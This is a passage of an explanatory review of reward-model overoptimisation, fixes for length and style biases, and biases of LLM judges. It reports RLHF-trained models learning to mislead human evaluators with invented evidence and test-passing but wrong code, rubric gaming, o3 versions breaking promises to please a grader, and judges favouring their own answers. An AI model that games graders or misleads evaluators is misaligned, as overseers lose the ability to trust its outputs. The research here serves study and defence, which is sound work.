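The gold model is the main weakness of the set-up, because it is a reward model too. If it overrated long answers, padding would count as a real improvement, and the smaller models would learn the same error from its labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the gap between labels and what people want, so their curves could understate the loss of quality. The models are also very small by current standards, so the shape of the curves is more useful now than the exact values.

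Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) updated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 draws. This peak grew very slowly, roughly with √(log M). For the smallest reward model, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

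In one theoretical model, doubling the achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons, M, to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Under this model, the KL limit should grow with log M, because a tighter limit wastes useful data and a looser one risks overoptimisation. The analysis does not yet include tests with human preferences or actual policy training.

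Training the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Smaller models, and models with a tighter KL limit, relied more on length.

### More convincing answers that are no more correct

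Optimisation can also make human judgement a less reliable check on quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, without knowing whether they were produced before or after training.

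For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues tried a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a couple of simple tests.

Correctness barely changed in any of these set-ups, but human approval rose. The last two columns of the table give the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, for questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

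| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering model learned to defend wrong answers more consistently, with invented or selectively chosen evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full suite, but evaluators usually found errors in programs like it with their first test.

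The question-answering result is weaker than it looks in the table. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which is too long to read properly in that time. Even before the model's training, they were wrong more than 40% of the time on a choice between two options, which is not far from guessing. The programming evaluators had ten minutes, could run the code, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, but their error rate still rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. However, the programming reward had a known gap, which Wen and colleagues chose because it resembled human habits.

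A control experiment used actual correctness as the reward. That training did improve correctness, and the resulting model misled people far less often when it was wrong. The flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seem to be responsible for the misleading behaviour. A developer's quick look at some outputs may be least reliable just after training on human approval.

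### Longer answers under rubrics

Rubrics score specific criteria, which should leave less room for proxy features than an overall impression does. They still leave some, because it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in its rubrics went to things a response should include, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content.

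In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical and science questions. During training, one language model checked each response against a rubric. Afterwards, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same criteria.

With the weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, much of the improvement was false. Among the criteria it newly credited to medical responses, the share of false credits, meaning those that all three panel models rejected, rose from 39% to 65% during training. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate test of health answers, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The training reward kept rising during this decline, so it gave no reason to stop training. With a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of false credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score reached 0.316.

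Better checking did not fix the gaps in the rubric itself. During medical training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the panel of three models used the rubric, it preferred the policy trained with the strong checker to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, it rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

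The rubric-free verdict isn't a neutral measure of quality, because the judges were instructed to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it made the judges more likely to prefer the original model. On HealthBench questions, where responses grew less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they present the link between the rubric's structure and longer answers as a correlation. I expect the direction of the results to hold up better than the exact numbers.

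*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also identifies rubric exploitation and proposes hiding some criteria during training so that a policy can't rely on a fixed list.

### Learning what the grader wants

Length and a confident tone raise the score under some graders, but working out what a particular grader rewards, and then doing it, raises the score under nearly all of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

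Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the effect of a grader's preferences from that of OpenAI leadership's preferences by changing what a model believed about each. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

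An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points over the run. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before any fine-tuning, so most of its gap came from the copy that kept its promises because it had learned that the grader rewards honesty.

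On 14 coding evaluations, where the documents described preferences about style, the models also favoured the grader's preferences more as training went on, although the trend varied in strength. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points. These results suggest that reward-seeking can develop as a side effect of ordinary training for capabilities. They don't show how the released o3 behaves, because that model also had safety training.

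Diverse training might spread the habit of working out what a grader prefers. Suppose that training covers 100 kinds of task and that each grader has its own quirk. Training reinforces a habit that suits one quirk on only 1% of the tasks, but it reinforces working out the grader's preferences on all of them. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can dominate after training even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training is diverse enough. Van der Weij and colleagues (2026) similarly predict in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

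Adding more kinds of task and more graders is one natural remedy for proxy features. If these models are right, this makes it harder for a policy to raise its score through length alone, but increases how much it can gain by learning what each grader scores highly.

### Weights, outputs and prompts

A developer can run into the same failure without training the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed an LLM judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects hadn't changed.

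Selection has the clearest limits. Best-of-N can only return responses sampled from the starting model, and its KL divergence from that model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. If the model exploits a flaw in the reward once in 10,000 responses, a pool of 16 has only about a 0.16% chance of containing the exploit. Changing the weights can make the same behaviour routine. If the exploit scores 0.92 higher than every other response, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 uses it about half the time.

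Prompts have no comparable limit. Capping the number of edited words doesn't cap the change in behaviour, because a single line can alter every response. A bad instruction also affects all later inputs until somebody removes it. However, developers can read and reverse a change to a prompt, which is much harder with a change to weights.

Wahi argues that we can't tell which of these methods is most vulnerable just from how far each moves a model from its starting point. A large change may lead to responses that the reward model scores accurately, while a small one may concentrate on an exploit close to the starting model. Results from Gao and colleagues support this. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N but reached a higher peak gold score, and the two methods looked similar at the same proxy score. A KL limit that works for best-of-N therefore may not work for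 reinforcement learning.

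## What happens when a known bias is removed from a reward model

A developer who finds that a reward model overrates long responses can adjust its scores, change its training data or alter the network. Most published corrections reduce the targeted feature's effect on the scores, at least on the responses used to test them. A policy trained on the corrected scores may still get worse, because the correction can remove useful information or shift the policy towards a different proxy feature.

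### Adjusting the scores

The simplest correction is a length penalty. During training, the developer replaces the reward r with

r − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier length example, a penalty of 0.62 per 100 words would cancel the bias exactly. But if 0.2 of the 0.62 reflected useful detail, the penalty would remove that too.

Post-hoc calibration estimates the length penalty from data. The developer fits a smooth curve of reward against length, then subtracts the curve's value from each response's score. The method doesn't require a linear relationship or retraining of the reward model, but it assumes that true quality does not depend on length. Lamparth and colleagues report that when Huang and colleagues (2025), who designed the method, applied it to 33 reward models, accuracy on the RewardBench test set rose by an average of 2.93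 points. Policies trained on the calibrated rewards gained about 7 to 9.5 points in a win rate adjusted for length.

### Changing the training pairs

When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data by length, their reward model's accuracy was close to chance. Bu and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on the same dataset and lost only 3.2 points of accuracy. However, their policy's answers shrank to 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting model, and the policy lost 45% of its comparisons and won 25%, with GPT-4o as the judge.

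Developers can also add tied pairs, in which two responses differ in length but are equally good. If d is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

which is lowest when d = 0. Suppose half the pairs in the length example were ties. A reward model that saw only length would then fit an effective win rate of 57.5% for the longer answer, instead of 65%, and its coefficient would fall from 0.62 to about 0.30. A model that can also recognise quality can fit the ties and the ordinary pairs at once. The hard part is finding pairs that really are equally good.

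RRM adds training pairs in which the rejected response was written for a different prompt. Some of these rejected responses are long and polished, which trains the reward model to rely less on length and polish. Lamparth and colleagues report that RRM raised a policy's length-adjusted win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% and shortened its answers, but the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

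Wang and colleagues kept all the pairs in their dataset but changed how much each one counted. They estimated how extra weight on each pair would affect the reward model's loss on different parts of RM-Bench, used these estimates to calculate weights that should help when the wrong response has the richer style, and retrained the model. Accuracy on those comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the correct response had the richer style, and from 70.6% to 69.1% when the styles matched. The correction made the model rely less on style but did not make it better at judging content.

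The correction also lowered accuracy on harmless prompts in the safety part of the benchmark, by 44 points on comparisons where the correct response had the richer style. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. The correction had reduced the weight of these pairs because they rewarded length, but the model also learned from them not to favour needless refusals. A more detailed target, which treated each subject area separately, gave a smaller gain of 10.2 points on the hardest comparisons and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points, but lowered the score on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

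### Separating quality from other features

Chen and colleagues (2024) designed ODIN, a reward model with two output layers, or heads, whose summed scores predict which response people prefer. They trained one head to track response length and the other, the quality head, to be uncorrelated with it, then discarded the length head. The quality head's correlation with length fell close to zero, and policies trained with it scored higher than ordinary ones at the same response length. When Bu and colleagues tried the design on WebGPT, their policy won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%. They compared the policies after the same number of training steps, not at equal length, so their result doesn't directly contradict the original one.

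Bu and colleagues instead kept the length head and let its weight depend on the prompt, because length should count differently in a request for a detailed explanation than in a request for a date. The resulting policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, and its answers were shorter than the uncorrected policy's.

These designs require a developer to name the unwanted feature. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method that aims to avoid this. CausalRM splits the network's internal representation of a response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. An additional predictor learns to predict the preferred response from the non-causal part, while training changes the representation to make that prediction fail. A penalty limits how much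 information the causal part carries. A decoder must reconstruct the original representation from both parts together, which discourages the network from discarding information.

Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models, better policies in mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. It is less clear whether the causal part contains only features that caused people's preferences. If longer answers win more often, length helps predict the preferred response, so the additional predictor discourages the network from putting length in the non-causal part. Only the limit on information discourages the network from putting length in the causal part, and that limit applies to useful information too. Preference data alone cannot establish which features caused people's choices.

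### Projecting out a direction

A reward model represents each response internally as a long list of numbers, or vector, h. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in this space that corresponds to a bias. For length, they average the vectors of verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers to the same questions, and scale the result to length one. This gives a vector p, called a probe. They then correct each response with

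h_corrected = h − α(p · h)p

The dot product p · h measures how far h extends along the probe's direction. With α = 1, the formula removes that component completely. For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the corrected vector is (0, 4). To remove several biases, the researchers first make the probes perpendicular to each other, then subtract the component along each one.

If the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w, this correction lowers the score by α(p · h)(w · p), so it works much like a length penalty but uses the network's own representation of verbosity instead of a word count.

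This method at least partly corrected biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position. The length correction narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and verbose correct answers. On RewardBench 2, it cut the older DeBERTa model's correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. Removing the uncertainty direction led reward models to favour direct answers on questions they could answer and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. The position correction significantly reduced variation between answer positions for three of the five models.

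Trying to remove sycophancy also removed useful agreement, so Fein and colleagues class this bias as resistant to removal. They class the preference for particular language models' writing styles the same way, because style is entangled with content.

Even when projection can reduce a bias, the strength required can differ between models. In the test with confidence labels, full projection raised the correlation for Skywork's Qwen3 8B model from 0.18 to 0.39, but α = 1.5 reduced it to 0.01. For AllenAI's model, half-strength projection raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.33, while full projection reduced it to 0.10.

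The corrections reduced general accuracy only slightly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after all three were applied together. Fein and colleagues' statistical test ruled out only a loss of more than 5 points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard, so the observed loss of 0.8 points is more reassuring than the test result.

### When the policy moves away from the test

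Suppose a developer tests a corrected reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from older chatbots. These answers are the audit distribution, the fixed set of responses used to test the reward model, and on them the correction has reduced the correlation between length and reward to zero. The developer then trains a policy against the corrected score, and the policy starts writing short, confident answers without caveats, which hardly appear among the 1,000 pairs. These new answers are the policy-induced distribution, the responses a policy produces after optimisation against a score. Whether the correction helped depends on how the reward model scores them.

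Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for one possible failure, in which correcting one proxy feature shifts the policy along another without improving true quality. They classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward.

| True quality | Other proxy features unchanged | Another proxy feature changes |
|---|---|---|
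| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A length correction succeeds if the policy stops padding its answers and nothing else gets worse. It succeeds with a side effect if the answers improve overall but become more flattering. It may have no effect if the policy was barely exploiting length.

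Overcorrection can have two causes. If the length penalty is too strong, a weaker one should improve on the original policy. If length carried real information about quality, perhaps no strength will help. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing several strengths to distinguish these cases.

The correction can also change how strongly the policy optimises the reward. Removing part of a reward often shrinks the spread of scores, which has the same effect as a larger KL penalty. The policy may then pad its answers less just because it is optimising the whole reward less strongly. A developer can check for this by rescaling the corrected rewards to their original spread and training again.

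### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution occurs in training by optimizing Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, against Skywork's Llama-based reward model. They used length penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, and at each strength they trained four policies with different random seeds for 600 steps each. The trained policies then answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended questions from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, they also stated the probability that their answer was correct.

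| Average over four runs | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The policies' confidence also became less informative. The chance that a correct answer received a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% with no penalty to 65% with the strongest penalty. The policies trained without a penalty had about the same confidence and accuracy as the starting model, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general. A developer who monitored only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked.

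This fits the definition of harmful substitution, since confidence changed and accuracy fell. The experiment is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, in which the policy makes up for lost length by sounding more confident. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in calibration error came from lower accuracy. The penalty could have reduced accuracy directly, with the rise in confidence playing little part.

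Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty removes hedging, which reward models already penalise. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether the reward model relied more on confidence in the trained policies' responses, or whether those policies refused more questions. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 0.29 to 0.52 across four runs at the strongest penalty. The experiment covered one small policy, one reward model and one training dataset.

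### The link between length and sycophancy

A length penalty might also make a policy more sycophantic if agreement takes fewer words than criticism. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where Reddit users had judged the poster at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0).

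The result depended on how the researchers measured sycophancy. When they used a separate yes-or-no verdict from the same models, the difference in length was only 15 characters and the interval included zero. The endorsement labels are more relevant here because they describe the responses whose length the researchers measured, but a language model assigned them. The study is also observational, so it doesn't show that shortening a response makes it more sycophantic.

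Removing a reward for verbosity might instead reduce sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues cite Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that training a policy to exploit a reward model's preference for either one increased both. In the Llama experiment, the length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy. When a user challenged a correct answer, the starting model switched to a wrong one 65% of the time. The trained policies did so 58%, 65% and 60% of the time, in order of increasing penalty.

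### Retesting two corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also compared post-hoc calibration with Fein and colleagues' projection method. They generated 64 responses to each prompt with a 1-billion-parameter model and used each of five reward models to select the best one. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, calibration appeared to work very well when they pooled the responses to all prompts. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

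Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt. Suppose answers to one prompt average 100 words and a reward of 1, while answers to another average 300 words and a reward of 3. Within each prompt, length has no effect on reward. A calibration that pools the prompts would still show reward rising by about 1 for each extra 100 words. Subtracting this trend removes the overall correlation but creates a penalty for longer answers within each prompt.

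The table shows the average correlation between length and reward within AlpacaEval prompts. The last two columns give the length-adjusted win rate of responses selected with the correction against those selected by the uncorrected reward model. A win rate below 50% means the correction made selection worse.

| Reward model | Original correlation | After projection | After calibration | Win rate, projection | Win rate, calibration |
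|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |

Calibration left all four newer models with a preference for shorter responses, but on GSM8K maths problems it left all five models with a preference for longer ones. On those problems, the accuracy of responses chosen by AllenAI's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while accuracy for the other four changed by less than a percentage point.

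Projection did better overall, but the AlpacaEval results also show the limits of checking length alone. Projection almost eliminated AllenAI's within-prompt correlation, yet produced the worst win rate in the table. After calibration, Skywork's smallest model preferred short responses more strongly than any other model, but its selections improved slightly. On GSM8K, projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The older DeBERTa model accounted for the entire gain, and the four newer models each changed by no more than 0.2 points.

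The comparison may favour projection. The two papers share authors, who were testing their own method against a competitor's and used calibration at its default strength, without tuning it for each reward model. Calibration changed the AlpacaEval win rate only slightly, with effects ranging from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.2.

### Why a fixed test set may not be enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from the audit distribution can always distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. This is true even if the developer knows the true quality of every test response.

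The proof uses a constructed example in which the original reward is length + confidence + quality, and the correction removes length. All three features vary independently in the test responses. Four developers use the same reward model, correction and test set, so they get identical test results. However, they train different starting models, and the way length relates to confidence and quality differs between those models' responses.

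If the features are normally distributed with variance 1, rewarding length moves the average of every other feature by its correlation with length, divided by β. Removing length from the reward reverses that movement. With β = 1, the four developers get these results:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
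|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length improves quality if the starting model's long answers tend to be poor, but does harm if they tend to be good. The test set does not show which situation applies.

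Confidence can *fall* in the substitution row because the formal definition counts a change in either direction as substitution. Ordinarily, substitution means only that a policy exploits another feature more. If length and confidence were negatively correlated, confidence would rise instead, and the proof would still work.

The theorem shows that fixed tests can fail, but not how often they do. In the example, the test responses come from a different distribution than the starting model's. A developer who tests on the starting model's responses and knows β can weight each one by e^(r/β) to estimate what the optimised policy will write. The estimate becomes unreliable when optimisation favours responses that the starting model rarely produces.

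Fixed tests also have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which the rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. They also cite Ivison and colleagues (2024), where the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench produced the worst of four policies. However, those policies differed by only 1.2 points on average, and each came from a single run.

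A second theorem states that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and the other proxy features in both policies' responses. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements define the outcomes, but it is still a useful guide to testing. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-N or a short training run with at least two different starting models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness.

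The guarantee covers only the features on the developer's list. A policy could pass the checks for length, confidence and sycophancy while inventing more quotations. Comparing averages can also miss a change that makes some answers much more flattering and others much less so. And the theorem assumes access to true quality, which developers lack.

### How well published corrections work

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference-trained models and found none with enough evidence to show that a correction succeeded without side effects. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the new AlpacaEval tests. Another 12 reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not separately measure how the correction affected policy quality.

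That standard is demanding, and a correction can succeed without meeting it. Several of the 12 reported substantial improvements. One method used a small additional model to absorb length bias. Human judges preferred the corrected policy 57% of the time, counting ties as half, and its answers were shorter. Another method added training pairs designed to separate length from content, and raised a policy's length-adjusted win rate from 19% to 37%. Side effects would have to be serious to outweigh gains of that size, although many of the results came from single training runs or automated judges. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained policy's responses.

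## How automated evaluators repeat the biases of reward models

Studies of corrected reward models often use an LLM judge to measure whether the policy improved. Like the reward model, the judge has usually learned from human or AI preferences, so it may overrate the same features.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

For a paired comparison, the judge receives a prompt with the user's question, two responses labelled A and B, and instructions on what makes a response good. It may write out some reasoning before it gives a verdict such as "A", which a separate program, the parser, extracts from the text. The model assigns a probability to each possible verdict, so its preference has a strength, much like the gap between two rewards. A simplified formula for the log of the odds that it picks A is

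(q_A − q_B) + b(f_A − f_B) + c

Here q is the quality that the judge perceives, f is a proxy feature such as length, b is the weight the judge gives that feature, and c is the advantage of coming first. Suppose the responses have the same length and c is 0.4. If they differ in quality by 0.3, the judge prefers whichever comes first. If they differ by 1, it prefers the better one in either order. Order therefore matters most when responses are close in quality or hard to tell apart.

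Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results cancels the position bias, c. It doesn't reduce b, the bias from features of the responses themselves, because swapping the order doesn't change those features. They include length, formatting, tone and resemblance to the judge's own writing.

The parser that extracts a judge's verdict can also introduce errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But their software counted any first-round verdict it couldn't parse as a vote for A and didn't record how often this happened, so they don't attribute the gain to the debate.

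### Why developers use judges

The main reason to use automated evaluators is cost. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) spent $77.81 to have two language models score 2,000 responses, and estimated that human labels would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Specialists can cost far more. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) puts an expert oncologist's rate at up to $500 an hour.

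Automated judges also allow evaluations at a scale that would be impractical with people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in five weeks for *Reliability without Validity*.

Judges also agree with people fairly often. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired responses with expert votes, GPT-4 agreed with people 80 to 85% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (81 to 82%). Recent judges score even higher on some questions with a correct answer. On JudgeBench, which covers areas such as mathematics and coding, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 96.4% of the labels, Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6%, and the weakest judge, Qwen 3 8B, matched 64.5%.

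Some of this agreement is luck. Cohen's κ corrects for that with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its κ was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. However, that rate would give a κ of 0.77, so something else must contribute. The likely reason is ties, because the 84.9% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. If so, the judge is better at recognising a clear winner than at recognising that there isn't one, which matters when a new model is only slightly different from the old one.

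Agreement with people also doesn't guarantee that a judge's preferences track more concrete measures of alignment. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found no correlation between judges' preferences and such measures.

### Order and length in two audits

Yang, Hou and Yang tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict 32.0% of the time when the responses swapped places, compared with 11.7 to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. The researchers also measured verbosity bias by adding a fixed string of harmless padding to responses. The bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

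Across the eight judges, accuracy and order flips had a correlation of −0.957, so more accurate judges tended to be less biased, but they still showed some bias. That figure comes from one dataset and two model families. Newer or larger judges were not always better. Only two of 18 comparisons between consecutive models in a series showed a significant gain in accuracy, both from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B.

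The audit by Norman and colleagues covers more judges and suggests a weaker link between a judge's strength and its bias. They showed every pair of responses in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the response shown first. The bias was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.3 for GPT-5.4-mini and 8.3 for the larger GPT-5.4.

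They also repeated comparisons to see whether judges gave the same verdict each time. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, the highest of any judge tested, but a position bias of 19.2 points, so one position won about 69% of its comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. A judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly consistent but useless, so a developer who checked only whether a judge repeated its verdicts would miss position bias.

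The ranking of judges depended heavily on the benchmark. Norman and colleagues give the largest shift as 14 places in their summary, but their table shows Llama 3.3 70B falling 15, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Many of the shifts mean little because all 21 judges had κ values within 0.14 of each other on MT-Bench, compared with a range of 0.60 on JudgeBench. But Llama's κ also fell sharply, from 0.47 to 0.28, so agreeing well with people's preferences evidently didn't make it good at spotting correct answers.

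The two audits seem to disagree about length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge), but they warn that this result comes from a single set of instructions. I would also be cautious because longer answers are often better, and when they are, even an unbiased judge should show some correlation. The padding test is more informative about bias because it adds length without adding anything useful.

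A third result suggests that length has a large effect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical answers, found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight, after accounting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. However, completeness was one of the five grading criteria, and longer medical answers may well be more complete.

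### Several judges can share an error

Taking a majority vote among judges can reduce errors, but only if the judges don't all make the same ones. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. With five judges, it is right 90% of the time. If the judges always make the same errors, the majority is still right only 75% of the time, however many vote.

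Yang, Hou and Yang measure how strongly judges' errors are correlated with ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. They first sampled the same judge several times on LLMBar and found a ρ of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Under their formula, three judges that are each 75% accurate reach only 75.5% together when ρ is 0.7.

In the actual test, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% with three votes and 48.2% with five. This is a poor illustration because independent votes shouldn't help a judge that does worse than chance. The better evidence is that the formula with ρ predicted accuracy on LLMBar with a typical error of 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 for the formula that assumes independence.

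Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. We would expect this if models from different companies share a preference for, say, long or well-formatted answers, because adding judges reduces only the errors they don't share.

### Judges and their own writing

A judge may rank its own answers first because it is biased or because they are the best. Ansari and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team answered 620 questions from US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the measure of bias is

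average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, the bias is +2.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors', but the other judges also put them first overall, so its bias was only 0.97. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the average bias by 0.09 places, which suggests that hiding names does little to prevent it. Removing the grading criteria made almost no difference either.

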